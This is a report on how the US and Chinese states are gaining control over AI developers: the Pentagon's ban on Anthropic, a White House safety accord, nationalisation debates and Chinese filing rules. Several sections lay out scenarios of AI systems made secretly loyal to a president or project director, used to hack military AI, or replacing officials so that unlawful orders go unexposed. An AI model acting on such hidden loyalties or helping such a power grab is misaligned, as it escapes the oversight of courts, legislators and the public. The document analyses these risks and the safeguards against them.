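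In August, District Judge Rita Lin in California set aside the designation made under the narrower law, which concerns sabotage or subversion by "an adversary". She held that a company openly enforcing the terms of its contract didn't fit that description. She also found that officials had wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticising the government, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

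On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the ban under the broader law, which covers the risk that any person might sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" how it works. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority reasoned that Anthropic had manipulated the product by training Claude to refuse certain tasks, and that the company's good motives made no difference. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, saying that the law doesn't treat honest and open restrictions as a supply-chain risk.

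After the appeals ruling, the government could keep enforcing the ban under the broader law, while Lin's decision against the other designation remained in force. Anthropic said it was considering seeking further review. The Pentagon could refuse to buy Claude, but it had not made Anthropic change the model.

The majority's reasoning could still affect every other supplier. If training a model to refuse counts as manipulating the product, so could training it to refuse unlawful orders, although officials would still have to show that excluding the model was necessary for national security. Klare reports that a presidential memorandum from early June also lets the government end contracts with suppliers whose conduct repeatedly conflicts with administration policy, though it bans the use of AI for unlawful surveillance of Americans. A company that relies on military contracts would have to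 weigh keeping its own restrictions against losing that business.

The Cairo Review cites reports from early June that the NSA, which is also part of the Department of War, was using Anthropic's best model, Mythos, to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks, presumably for future cyberattacks. It also says that Anthropic had placed engineers inside the agency to help. The reports appeared before the 180 days were up, so the NSA wasn't necessarily breaking the ban, but they suggest that officials found the model too useful to do without.

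The NSA could decide which networks to examine and what to do with the weaknesses it found, while Anthropic still built and updated the model. This arrangement could give both more power than they would have separately, because the agency gains first use of abilities the public doesn't have, and the company's engineers gain access to one of the most secretive parts of the state. The arrangement could also weaken a check on both, because each has less reason to expose a partner it depends on.

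### Why the government has not seized a developer

The government had little need to seize Anthropic in 2026. It could stop foreign access to the company's models by sending a letter, and the Pentagon could buy models about as good from competitors. A takeover would have been a difficult way to gain anything more. The Cairo Review lists the questions it would raise about compensation, liability, intellectual property, competition law and the Constitution, and notes that the labs are tied to cloud contracts, chip purchases and energy deals. The government would also have trouble keeping the researchers, who could quit.

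The law is another obstacle. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered the seizure of most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* that he couldn't do so without authority from Congress. The Defense Production Act originally allowed the government to requisition some kinds of property, but Congress let that part lapse in 1953. The law on military conscription still lets a president take over plants that refuse certain orders for the armed forces, but Congress wrote it with factories in mind, and it is doubtful that it covers an AI developer's models and research.

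Congress could remove much of this uncertainty with a new law. President Wilson took over the railways in 1917 under a wartime statute, and Congress then set terms for paying their owners. The Fifth Amendment would similarly require the government to pay fair compensation for taking over an AI company, which could mean hundreds of billions of dollars for one of the largest. A draft bill from Senator Marsha Blackburn mentions "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" in connection with artificial superintelligence, which The Cairo Review interprets as contingency planning.

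The essay names four developments that could bring Washington closer to such a step:

- a model that crosses a widely recognised threshold, for instance in biological engineering or autonomous research;
- a major advance that officials discover too late or can't evaluate for themselves;
- military dependence so deep that the armed forces demand guaranteed access;
- a geopolitical shock, such as a Chinese breakthrough.

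If a company automated its research in secret and was found out, the discovery could cause the second of these. Secrecy would give the company's leaders more time to act, but it would also strengthen the case for the government to take the company away from them.

### Shares in AI companies

Owning part of a company is different from controlling its models. The Commerce Department did not need shares to get Fable withdrawn, and a small non-voting stake would not give the government any say over what a company releases.

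In early June, Trump said his team would "look into" having AI companies give the public an ownership stake. Officials had reportedly already held preliminary talks with companies about buying shares. According to *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* (Kalash, 2026), OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving the government a 5% stake. Washington set a precedent when it took a stake in the chipmaker Intel.

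Senator Bernie Sanders's proposed American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would go much further. It would take half the stock of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and other leading AI companies through a one-time tax paid in shares. PYMNTS reported that the government would hold voting shares and have equal representation on each board. With half the votes, it could block decisions it disliked, but would usually need at least one other director or shareholder to vote with it to pass its own. Sanders argues that AI companies built their products on humanity's collective knowledge, so the public should share in the wealth.

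Kalash supports small public stakes in AI companies if they stay passive. An independent fund would hold the shares, with its voting rights capped or suspended, and officials would gain no power over models' outputs. He warns that without such barriers the government would be shareholder, customer, regulator and competition authority at once, and might go easy on a company because it shared in that company's success. A stake without these barriers could concentrate power more than either private or public control, because it would give company leaders and officials a shared interest in protecting each other.

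Adam Thierer's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026) opposes both full and partial government ownership of AI companies. He argues that competition between companies shows which ideas work, and that government ownership would lead officials to choose which firms and technical approaches to support. He also sees a threat to free speech. He thinks broad taxes or general regulations would be a less dangerous way to address concerns that AI's profits will go to too few people.

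The strongest argument for nationalisation is that, if one organisation is going to control superintelligent AI, a government project would be more accountable than a company. Voters can remove a president but not a chief executive, provided that elections stay free, and the project could in principle answer to Congress and the courts. Aschenbrenner's security argument also supports nationalisation, since the state has more experience than a start-up of guarding weapons and secrets. But nationalisation would remove organisations that could resist the government between elections. Private ownership allowed Anthropic to refuse the Pentagon in February and to sue when the government punished it, which a fully nationalised developer could not have done.

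### The White House accord and the Super Intelligence Force

In the autumn, the administration turned to voluntary promises. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's SpaceX, which now includes xAI, signed an accord with Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Anthropic signed four days after the appeals court upheld the Pentagon's ban on its products.

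On 4 October, Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate federal AI policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. Other members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the director of the government's personnel office. The task force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

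The Justice Department then announced its own task force on 5 November. According to an analysis in the National Law Review, prosecutors should notify the task force, when it asks, before they open an investigation, bring charges or settle a case involving AI. The task force doesn't appear to have a formal veto over these cases. It is also the department's main contact with the Super Intelligence Force, so people close to the president could hear early about a case against an AI company.

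The accord had no firm timetable until 3 December, when Clayton's group met the signatories. According to CNA (2026), the companies agreed that by 31 December 2026 each would form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and announce a process for introducing internal controls. By 31 January 2027, they would have minimum standards for those controls and would "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

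These commitments are meant to ensure that models' behaviour in "critical areas" is monitored, but the companies and officials had not fully defined those areas, according to *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 that relayed an American official's account to Semafor. The stated aim is to stop models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways. Such monitoring might catch an AI acting on its own, but it wouldn't necessarily catch one obeying a chief executive's secret instructions.

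The Associated Press report that Fortune carried says the industry would effectively police itself under the accord. The terms support this, since the companies hire the auditors, write the standards and appoint the board committees. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor calling the accord "nonbinding". A company that missed a deadline would break a promise but not a law, so the signatories could decide whether the accord had any effect.

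The accord may deserve to be taken more seriously, because the government that asked for these promises had recently withdrawn one signatory's models and banned its products from military systems. The other signatories therefore know that a company can suffer for not cooperating. But if companies comply because they fear such treatment, their compliance depends on officials' goodwill as much as on the written terms. The accord could then restrain a company that has fallen out with the administration but do little to restrain one it favours.

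### How much control had passed by December 2026

The government had gained much more of some powers over AI than of others.

| Power | Who had the last word | What the other side could do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Using a model before release | The developer | Officials could ask for up to 30 days' access, and expected to get it |
| Deciding whether and to whom to release it | The developer at first, but the government could override it | The developer could argue that export law didn't apply |
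| Changing a model's instructions or restrictions | The developer | The Pentagon could refuse to buy the model and bar contractors from using it in its work |
| Ordering a new model | The developer | Officials could offer contracts, and could try to use the Defense Production Act |

The federal government had gained the most control over the release of models, where it had shown that it could overrule a company within hours. Its legal basis for doing so was contested, and Congress had set no standards. The government had hardly any control over the development of new models, because company leaders still decided which models to train, what loyalties and restrictions to train into them, and which staff could use them first.

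The new federal powers mostly let the government block things. They could hinder a company leader who wanted to profit from a dangerous model, but they wouldn't give a president an AI system loyal to him personally. For that, the government would need to direct a model's training, with a company's cooperation or by compulsion. A successful order under the Defense Production Act to retrain a model would therefore be a bigger step towards a handover of control than a 5% government stake in OpenAI.

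A small part of the government held the powers that had passed to it. The Commerce Department withdrew Fable through an unpublished letter, the NSA's tests are classified, and the Super Intelligence Force reports to the president and his chief of staff. Courts had reviewed the Pentagon's ban, but Congress had played little part in any of these decisions. If the handover continued this way, control would pass from a few company leaders to a few people in the executive branch, and the rest of the government would have limited ways to check how they used it.

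## Who gains in the United States once the state is in control

A handover would strengthen some parts of the state far more than others. The president, the intelligence agencies, the armed forces, Congress and the courts would each gain or lose something different. The companies would too, and they would probably keep running the systems under government control.

### What each actor gains and loses

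The president would gain the most. He heads the executive branch, which would run any government project, and he commands the armed forces, which would be the project's most important customer. He could have models trained to his specification instead of choosing among those that companies offer. But officials in the executive branch don't always agree with him. In late November 2026, Trump said he had thought about the government owning part of Nvidia, which designs the leading AI chips. His Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, argued against it, according to Townhall's *Trump Pushes Federal Stake in Nvidia As Cabinet Official Warns Against It* (2026).

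The intelligence agencies would learn early what new AI models can do. The National Security Agency already tests models' hacking abilities, and the director of national intelligence leads the Super Intelligence Force, whose members include Bessent and Vice President JD Vance (Carter 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Officials who understood the models better than the president did could mislead him about them. Their advantage would shrink once AI did most of the analysis, because the president could then consult the models directly.

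The armed forces would gain better weapons and a guaranteed supply of models, but the people in them would lose influence. A president has to worry whether a general's soldiers will follow an order. If machines replace the soldiers and obey the president directly, the general has little left to bargain with.

Congress might gain leverage, because a government project would need public money, which Congress controls, instead of money from investors and customers. But that control has gaps, since the second Trump administration has acquired stakes in 41 companies without congressional approval, according to a Cato Institute analysis in CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. Davidson and colleagues also warn of something like the "resource curse" of oil-rich states. A government that can fund itself with AI revenue depends less on its taxpayers, and so has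 less reason to keep them prosperous.

Courts would have more to review, since constitutional limits on searches and on punishing speech apply to the government and mostly not to private companies. But a judge can act only if someone can sue and get evidence from a classified project.

The companies would lose the authority to decide what they release. In return, their leaders might get contracts, protection from competitors and a role inside the state. Davidson and colleagues imagine a project called Prometheus, which the American government launches in 2030 under a director with very broad authority. He replaces his researchers with AI that answers only to him, has it make the military's new systems secretly loyal to him, and eventually surrounds the White House with robots. A president who takes over a developer therefore still needs to keep the person running it in check.

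### Replacing the people who could refuse

A president who wants to act unlawfully needs lawyers, officials and soldiers to cooperate. He could gain power by replacing them with AI that obeys him.

Davidson and colleagues describe how this could begin. A popular president announces that AI will take over work throughout the executive branch. He demands that the systems put his directives first and check only minimally whether those directives are legal. The press protests and some officials resign, but he goes ahead and pressures the courts into allowing it. Opponents would struggle to say when he had broken the constitutional order, and therefore when to resist.

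An unlawful order is more likely to stay secret when fewer people have to handle it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an order has to pass through 1,000 people and each has a 1% chance of exposing it. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody exposes it is about 0.004%. If AI does the work of all but 20 of them, the chance rises to about 82%. Real officials influence one another, so the true numbers would differ. A president could also reduce the risk of exposure by choosing the remaining 20 for their loyalty.

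AI staff could strengthen a president without breaking the law. Governments rarely use many of their legal powers because they don't have enough people. With cheap AI labour, a president could have every opponent's taxes, permits and campaign accounts searched for violations, and leave his allies alone. Davidson and colleagues are especially worried about automation in institutions that exist to check the executive, such as electoral commissions.

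A president would probably also need force to dissolve Congress or stay in office after losing an election. Autonomous weapons that follow the commander-in-chief's orders even when those orders are illegal would provide it. In another of the invented scenarios, a president who lacks such weapons at first joins a few officials in keeping a centralised AI project's best hacking tools for themselves. He uses the tools to break into the military's AI systems, disable some of them and impose martial law with the rest.

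Training government AI to follow the law would block part of this route, but this safeguard would be least reliable in a constitutional crisis, when the president, Congress and the courts may disagree about what the law requires. Somebody has to decide beforehand whose interpretation the AI will accept. If it defers to the president's lawyers, it will help him, and even if it defers to the courts, it might obey him for weeks before a judge rules against him and it stops. Many people may not want a weapon to make legal judgements. Davidson and colleagues note that current military AI follows instructions and leaves legality to its human operators.

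### How a military coup would differ

Officers plotting a coup have no legal authority to automate the government and can't openly ask for the whole army's obedience, so they would have to prepare in secret and act quickly. Davidson and colleagues cite a count of more than 200 successful coups around the world between 1950 and 2010, but mature democracies rarely see even an attempt.

AI could help such plotters before it replaced any soldiers. If most officers relied on the same AI adviser for strategy, a few senior officers with access to the strongest hacking tools could break into it and use it to tell everyone at the same moment that the coup had broad support and had already succeeded. Plotters in older coups used captured radio stations for the same purpose. The plan would work only if officers trusted the adviser more than their colleagues, and it would be much harder if they used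 several competing advisers.

In an automated army, a coup's success would depend on whose orders the machines accept. If they obey the president above all, he is protected from his generals, but a general who controlled them could act alone. To avoid both problems, Davidson and colleagues suggest putting many different officers in charge of small groups of weapons, or requiring several people to approve any order to a large group, perhaps with a court able to veto it. They also suggest off-switches that don't depend on the AI's own judgement. But whoever held the switches could disable the forces defending the constitution as easily as the rebels.

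These safeguards would obstruct both a president and a general, but a president could remove them more easily because he can argue in public that they slow the country's defence. An American general is therefore less likely than a president to succeed, unless hurried automation leaves too many weapons under one officer's command.

### A pact between a president and company leaders

A president and the head of an AI company could help each other, because each has powers the other lacks. The president can order the armed forces to adopt a model, and the head of the company can decide whom that model is loyal to. The president could also protect the company from prosecutors in return for its silence about how the president used its AI. Neither arrangement would require the government to own the company.

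Trump's recent dealings with technology companies show how much influence a president can have over who runs them. In November 2026, Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive less than two weeks after removing him. Mint's *Maybe I should do it* (2026) reports that the board allegedly acted under intense lobbying from the White House. In August 2025, Trump called on the head of the chipmaker Intel to resign, and within days announced that the same man had agreed to give the government 10% of the company, according to CBS News. Company leaders have also made offers themselves. Sam Altman reportedly wanted the other leading AI companies to give the government stakes like the one OpenAI had discussed (Moon, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, 2026).

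These were bargains over jobs, money and industrial policy, and nothing in them suggests a plan to seize power. But they show that a president who owns no shares in a company can still help decide whether its chief executive keeps his job. That influence would be useful if he wanted the company's cooperation in something worse.

A pact between the president and an AI company's leader to seize power would be unstable, because each would have a reason to betray the other first. The president couldn't easily tell whose orders the models would follow if the two men disagreed. The leader couldn't stop the president from arresting him once the government could run the models without him.

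Elections also make such a pact riskier. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) notes that technology companies still need Trump for government contracts, but the Democrats who won Congress in November may investigate what the companies did for him. Elon Musk, who has advised Trump and runs an AI developer, could be one of their targets. Musk gave $158 million to a group supporting the Republican Senate candidate in Texas, according to Bangladesh Chronicle's *US midterm results*, but the Democrat won.

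### One national project or several

After a handover, the government could supervise several private developers or merge them into a single project. It might not need to nationalise any company to do this. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, suggests that the Defense Production Act could let officials claim so much computing power that nobody outside the project could train a frontier model. Whether this would be feasible, especially without approval from Congress or the courts, is contested.

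Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Hadshar and Davidson, examines whether such a merger would be a good idea. The case for it is mostly about racing and security. Companies that fear being overtaken have a reason to neglect safety, and a single project would have no Western competitor. It could also use the government's best defences against spies and would have fewer systems to protect. Another argument is that each additional project adds a chance that someone builds an AI that escapes human control.

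Hadshar and Davidson doubt that these benefits are large. Regulation could slow a race between companies, and teams inside a single project might still race each other. Competition also gives companies reasons to publish safety research and look for faults in one another's models. The government could require several companies to meet high security standards. A single project might attract more serious attacks because it would be a more valuable target.

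Their main objection is that one project would concentrate power. It would have the combined resources of all the companies, and no rival with the expertise and the incentive to expose its wrongdoing. People outside it would get worse AI, because the project wouldn't have to sell its best models to keep up with a competitor. It would also be closer to the White House than any of several projects could be, because the president's attention is limited.

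Davidson and colleagues also argue that if several developers are about equally good, the government can use one company's AI to monitor another's, whereas a sole developer would have to audit itself. The AI it used for the audit could have the same secret loyalty as the models under inspection. Every department and military unit would depend on that supplier, so a single flaw could compromise all of them.

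Hadshar and Davidson's best guess is that centralisation is "probably net bad", but they are very uncertain. Much depends on how concentrated power would become without it. If one company is about to pull far ahead of the others, its rivals will soon stop being a check on it anyway, and a carefully designed public project might be safer. While several companies remain close competitors, as they appeared to be in 2026, merging them would remove a check that already works.

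Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, compares private projects, a national project and a partnership between the United States, its allies and companies. He judges a national project to be the most secure and the most prone to misuse. He rates the allied partnership, which he likens to the programme that built the F-35 fighter, best on legitimacy, safety and resistance to misuse, but considers it the least feasible. Allies would have some leverage, because companies in the Netherlands and Taiwan make the machines and chips that an American project would need. But Belfield doubts that Asian allies who depend on the United States for their defence could credibly threaten to withhold them.

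### Safeguards for a centralised project

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether to centralise and asks how to make a government project safer. She mainly proposes that Congress give binding authority to a board of technical experts. At several points in a model's development, the technical team would have to present evidence that it was safe to continue, and a supermajority of the board would have to agree. These points include the start of training, the first use of the model inside the project, and any expansion of what the model can access. Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run, but extending the pause would require more senior approval. Staff could also dispute a decision anonymously through a representative, with stronger legal protection for whistleblowers.

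Most of these measures are meant to prevent accidents and loss of control. They would also hinder a plotter, particularly the vote before a model's first internal use, because a director could then begin using the model to build a disloyal successor model. But once AI has replaced the technical staff, few people are left to halt a run or report a concern. And a board can't restrain the president if he can dismiss its members and appoint loyalists.

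Davidson and colleagues propose safeguards aimed more directly at coups. Congressional committees, courts and ideally allied countries would oversee the project, and legislators from every major party would receive information about its capabilities. The project's rules would forbid using AI for the political gain of a person or party, and no single official would have too much authority. Several companies would sell access to the models. Hadshar and Davidson also suggest barring the project from lobbying, buying advertisements or investing in the media.

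But a sufficiently powerful president or project director could ignore or repeal such rules. Hadshar and Davidson think these rules would be less robust than competition, because companies have to compete to survive, whereas a project shares its technology only as long as its policy requires it. Technical controls might be harder to remove. Belfield describes chips that would begin a training run only after every party had approved it cryptographically, giving each a veto. Such chips still need research, and a veto over training would not stop someone from misusing an existing model.

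### Whether elections and the Constitution would hold a president back

On 3 November 2026, five months after Trump's order on early access to AI models, Democrats took control of both chambers of Congress from Trump's Republicans. Republicans had held the Senate by 53 seats to 47, according to Outlook India's *US Midterm Election Results 2026* (2026). By the next day, Democrats and allied independents had at least 54 Senate seats to the Republicans' 44, with two races uncalled. The Indian Express' *US midterm election results 2026* (2026) reported that they also had 228 of the 435 House seats, with 68 uncalled.

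Trump could not prevent Democrats from winning the House and Senate, and he said he would accept the result. He had earlier warned that noncitizens would vote in large numbers and had filed lawsuits in Alaska and California, according to the Associated Press' *Democrats win the US House and Senate*. NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026) reported that Democrats even won at least three Florida districts that the state's Republican legislature had redrawn to stop them. This is good evidence that control of part of the state can still change hands during a handover. It is much weaker evidence about an election in which one candidate has an AI workforce that nobody else can match, or in which AI loyal to the president helps run the vote.

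The midterms also left Trump in control of the executive branch, which had gained the new powers over AI. From January 2027, the Democratic majorities can investigate how officials use those powers, reject his nominees for judgeships and permanent Cabinet posts, and bargain over the annual spending bills. NPR notes that he can still veto bills they pass. Even if Democrats win both uncalled seats, they would have 56 senators, short of the 67 needed to override a veto or remove an impeached president if all 100 vote. They could refuse to fund a national AI project or attach conditions to the money, but they would need Republican votes to pass a law restricting AI over his veto.

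Investigations depend heavily on people who testify or leak documents. AI staff loyal to the president would do neither, so a congressional committee might have no insider to question. But if Congress had a legal right to read complete logs of the instructions given to government AI, automation could make the executive branch easier to investigate than it is now.

Courts face a similar problem because they rely on the executive branch to enforce their rulings. The federal marshals who carry out court orders belong to the Justice Department. In the assistance stage, a president who defies a judge has to ask many officials to do the same, and some will refuse. In the institutional replacement stage, the AI doing those officials' jobs would comply with the ruling only if someone had built it to.

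State governments offer better protection against a rigged election than against force. They run elections, including those for president, and having their own officials and police makes them independent of the president in ways that Congress and the courts are not. Democrats were on course in November to hold a majority of governorships for the first time since 2010, according to International Business Times' *Democrats Flip House and Senate in 2026 Midterms* (2026). Governors command the National Guard in their states, but the president can call it into federal service, and an automated federal army would badly outmatch human guardsmen.

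This suggests that the risk of a president concentrating power peaks in the institutional replacement stage, because the checks on him work mainly through people who could refuse to help him, and AI would replace those people. The peak could come earlier if the armed forces automated before the rest of the government. In either case, officials would have to decide in advance how many suppliers to use, who commands the machines, and whose interpretation of the law the machines follow. Voters, legislators and judges will have much more influence over those choices before the machines are in place than afterwards.

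Term limits make it uncertain which president would benefit. The Constitution bars anyone from being elected president more than twice, so Trump's term should end in January 2029. If AI has not replaced most of the government's staff by then, his successor, who could be a Democrat, will inherit whatever he has built. A term limit might tempt a president to act before he leaves office, but it also gives him a selfish reason to want the AI to obey the law if he expects his opponents to command it after him.

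## How the Chinese Party-state supervises AI developers

Private companies build most of China's leading AI models, as they do in the United States. But Chinese officials already help decide what these companies release, who can buy them and where their staff travel. Several agencies share these powers and often use them without issuing a formal order.

### Filing a model before the public can use it

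The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the country's internet regulator and also the office of a Party commission. It decides which AI services reach the Chinese public. Under the central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), a company whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm. Rules from 2022 already required a similar filing for algorithms that recommend videos or news.

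A developer must stop its model from producing banned content, such as calls to overturn the socialist system. If the model still produces such content, the developer must correct the model, by retraining or other means, and report the incident. Inspectors can ask where the training data came from, how staff labelled it and how the algorithms work. If a violation is serious, or the developer refuses to correct it, regulators can suspend the service.

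TC260, a standards committee, turned these duties into more specific requirements in its *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). These included a security assessment of the hardware and software underlying a model. Developers also had to sample questions that a model should refuse and show that it refused at least 95% of them.

By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed the filing, 133 of them in the previous two months, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). A further 955 applications, which run on models already filed, had registered with the regulator's local offices. Each must show users which model it runs on.

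Officials do pursue companies that fail to file their models. Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展* describes a 2025 national campaign that first targeted unfiled models. By June, platforms in Shanghai alone had taken more than 2,700 rule-breaking AI agents offline. The city's regulator also summoned the company behind the chatbot app Zhumengdao because its characters had produced vulgar content.

However, the 2023 measures exempt companies and research institutes that develop and use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A developer could therefore automate its research with an unreleased model and never file it. The American review of planned releases has much the same weakness. Even for public models, the Chinese tests mainly check for forbidden content, so a model with a secret loyalty to its developer's founder could pass them.

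In August 2025, the industry ministry and other departments proposed ethics reviews that could narrow this gap. Experts would have to re-examine certain research projects, including work on highly autonomous decision systems and on systems that steer public opinion.

### Reviews of data and foreign deals

The CAC also leads cybersecurity reviews. The ride-hailing company Didi listed its shares in New York in June 2021, and within days the CAC opened a review and ordered app stores to remove Didi's app. A year later it fined the company about 8 billion yuan ($1.2 billion). Since 2022, platforms with personal data on more than a million users have had to apply for a review before listing abroad.

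Two economic agencies, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) and the commerce ministry, review foreign investments that could affect national security. *The Meta-Manus deal* (Zhou, 2026) describes the process. A foreign investor must file in advance if a deal would give it control of a company in a sensitive field, which includes important internet services and key technologies. An investor with much less than half the shares can count as having control if it could materially influence the company's decisions, staff, finances or technology. The three stages of review last 15, 30 and 60 working days, and officials can extend the third. They can approve the deal, attach conditions or prohibit it, and can make the parties undo a completed deal.

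Since 1 July 2026, companies have also faced a unified set of rules on investing abroad. Xie, Huang and colleagues, lawyers at the firm Han Kun, point out that under these rules a company can't get around restrictions on technology exports by sending its engineers to work in another country or by training foreign staff. Officials can order a violator to sell its foreign assets, fine it up to 10% of the investment and ban it from investing abroad for up to three years. The rules also create a security review for outbound investment, but its scope still depends on further regulations.

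### Party organisations and special shares

The Communist Party's constitution calls for a Party organisation in any workplace with at least three full members, and the Company Law requires companies to provide the conditions for its activities. In state-owned enterprises, these organisations discuss and decide major questions. Their formal role is weaker in private companies, where they promote the Party's policies, recruit members and monitor whether the business obeys the law, but have no general right to overrule managers.

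The Company Law sets no specific penalty for a private company that neglects its Party organisation, but few founders have reason to do so, since they need officials' goodwill for many other things. A branch inside a lab could give the Party information from people who work there. It is hard for outsiders to establish how much a particular branch knows about the company's models or influences them.

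State bodies can also buy small shareholdings that carry special rights, often called "golden shares". In April 2021, an investment company owned by three state bodies bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and took one of its three board seats. ByteDance makes the Doubao chatbot and founded TikTok. In January 2023, a fund linked to the CAC took 1% of a subsidiary of Alibaba, the e-commerce company that makes the Qwen models. Such stakes earn the state very little money, but a board seat lets an official see internal plans and object to them. A 1% stake with a board seat can therefore give the state more influence than the 5% of OpenAI that the American government has discussed owning, if the OpenAI stake came without votes.

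Companies have no general legal duty to sell these shares. But a company that refused would still need licences from the same authorities, so companies might find the offer harder to refuse than one from an ordinary investor.

### Duties to the security services

Article 7 of the 2017 National Intelligence Law requires all organisations and citizens to "support, assist and cooperate with" state intelligence work in accordance with the law. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies ask for that help. Anyone who obstructs their work can face up to 15 days' detention, or prosecution if the obstruction amounts to a crime. Separate laws on cybersecurity and data require companies to help the police and security services with investigations.

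Lawyers disagree about how far Article 7 reaches, because the phrase "in accordance with the law" could limit it, and another article requires agencies to respect people's rights. In practice, a developer would have few ways to enforce those limits. Chinese courts answer to the Party, and the law requires anyone who learns of secret intelligence work not to disclose it. An engineer at an American company who learned of a secret intelligence request could resign and describe it to a journalist or a member of Congress, at some legal risk. A Chinese engineer would take a much greater risk and would have no independent legislature to turn to.

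### State customers and computing power

Government departments and state-owned enterprises buy a lot of AI. According to the Cairo Review, the body that supervises the largest state-owned enterprises has pushed them to invest in computing and to support industrial groups that apply AI. China's plan for 2026–2030 also covers government purchases of computing services, leasing of computing power, model evaluation and a national system for allocating capacity. A developer that ignored official priorities would risk losing contracts and cheap computing power, even if it had broken no law.

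Local governments also control some of these benefits. Many subsidise electricity or give start-ups vouchers for computing time. Central agencies can influence which chips developers buy. In September 2025, the CAC reportedly told large technology companies to stop ordering a chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market.

These tools are weaker against a developer that has its own money and data centres. DeepSeek, whose cheap reasoning model R1 drew worldwide attention in January 2025, grew out of a hedge fund run by its founder, Liang Wenfeng, and did not depend on state contracts for its early work.

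### Permission to travel

In May 2026, Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* reported that some people doing advanced AI work at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now needed official approval before going abroad. The report relied on anonymous sources and didn't identify the agencies responsible. Chinese officials had long imposed similar limits on academics and managers of state-owned enterprises. Tom's Hardware noted that some AI engineers previously had to report their travel plans but could still leave.

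Fortune (2026) found it unclear whether the travel limits depended on seniority or role. Chinese law allows central government departments to stop a citizen from leaving the country if they decide that the trip might endanger national security. They can therefore stop someone who refuses to ask for permission.

### Ant Group and the discipline of founders

The treatment of Jack Ma is the best-known precedent for disciplining a technology founder. Ma founded Alibaba and controlled Ant Group, a financial company whose payment app had around a billion users. In autumn 2020, Ant was about to sell roughly $34 billion of shares in Shanghai and Hong Kong, which would have been the largest share sale in history. The securities regulator had already approved the Shanghai portion.

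In a speech in Shanghai on 24 October, Ma accused regulators of holding back innovation and compared Chinese banks to pawnshops. On 2 November, the central bank and three other regulators summoned him and Ant's two top executives. The same day, officials published draft rules that would make online lenders fund at least 30% of the loans they made jointly with banks. Ant had arranged more than 2 trillion yuan in loans but kept only about 2% of them on its own books. The Shanghai exchange suspended the share sale on 3 November, two days before trading was due to start, saying Ant might no longer meet the listing conditions. Ant then halted the Hong Kong sale.

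The Wall Street Journal later reported, citing unnamed Chinese officials, that Xi Jinping, the Party's leader, had personally decided to stop the sale. The government has never confirmed this. Officials also had a legitimate financial reason to intervene, because banks would have borne most of the losses if Ant's borrowers had stopped paying. But this risk already existed when they cleared the sale, so it can't explain why they acted ten days after the speech.

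The campaign that followed lasted more than two years. In December 2020, the competition regulator opened an investigation into Alibaba, and the following April it fined the company 18.2 billion yuan ($2.8 billion) for stopping merchants from selling on rival platforms. Regulators made Ant restructure under the central bank's supervision. In January 2023, Ant announced that Ma would give up control, reducing his voting rights from more than half to about 6%. Regulators fined Ant and its subsidiaries about 7 billion yuan that July. Meanwhile, other agencies punished Didi and banned much of the private tutoring industry from making a profit.

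Ma stayed out of public view for almost three months and then spent long periods abroad. Officials removed his control over Ant without confiscating Ant or Alibaba, and without needing to charge him with a crime. In February 2025 he reappeared at a meeting between Xi and leading entrepreneurs, which Liang also attended. Officials used Ma's presence to signal that private business was welcome again.

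AI founders have good reason to remember that Ma, despite his enormous wealth, fame and influential shareholders, couldn't complete a share sale after officials turned against it. However, Ant was unusually exposed, because it worked in finance and needed official approval at that moment. A small lab that funds itself and releases little would give officials fewer obvious occasions to intervene, at least until they learned what it had built.

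### Manus and the sale that China undid

The Party-state put similar pressure on the company behind Manus, an AI agent that can plan and carry out tasks with little human help, even though the company had already left China. The company isn't one of the labs that train the largest models, but the evidence is firmer because the order against its sale is public, whereas reports of travel limits at DeepSeek rely on anonymous accounts.

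Engineers at a Beijing company, Butterfly Effect, developed the early version of Manus, according to a legal analysis published by Chambers. A Singapore company of the same name released it in March 2025 and soon raised $75 million in a round led by the American investor Benchmark. By the middle of the year, the business had moved its headquarters and core team to Singapore. On 29 December, Manus announced that it was joining Meta, the owner of Facebook, for a reported $2 billion to $2.5 billion.

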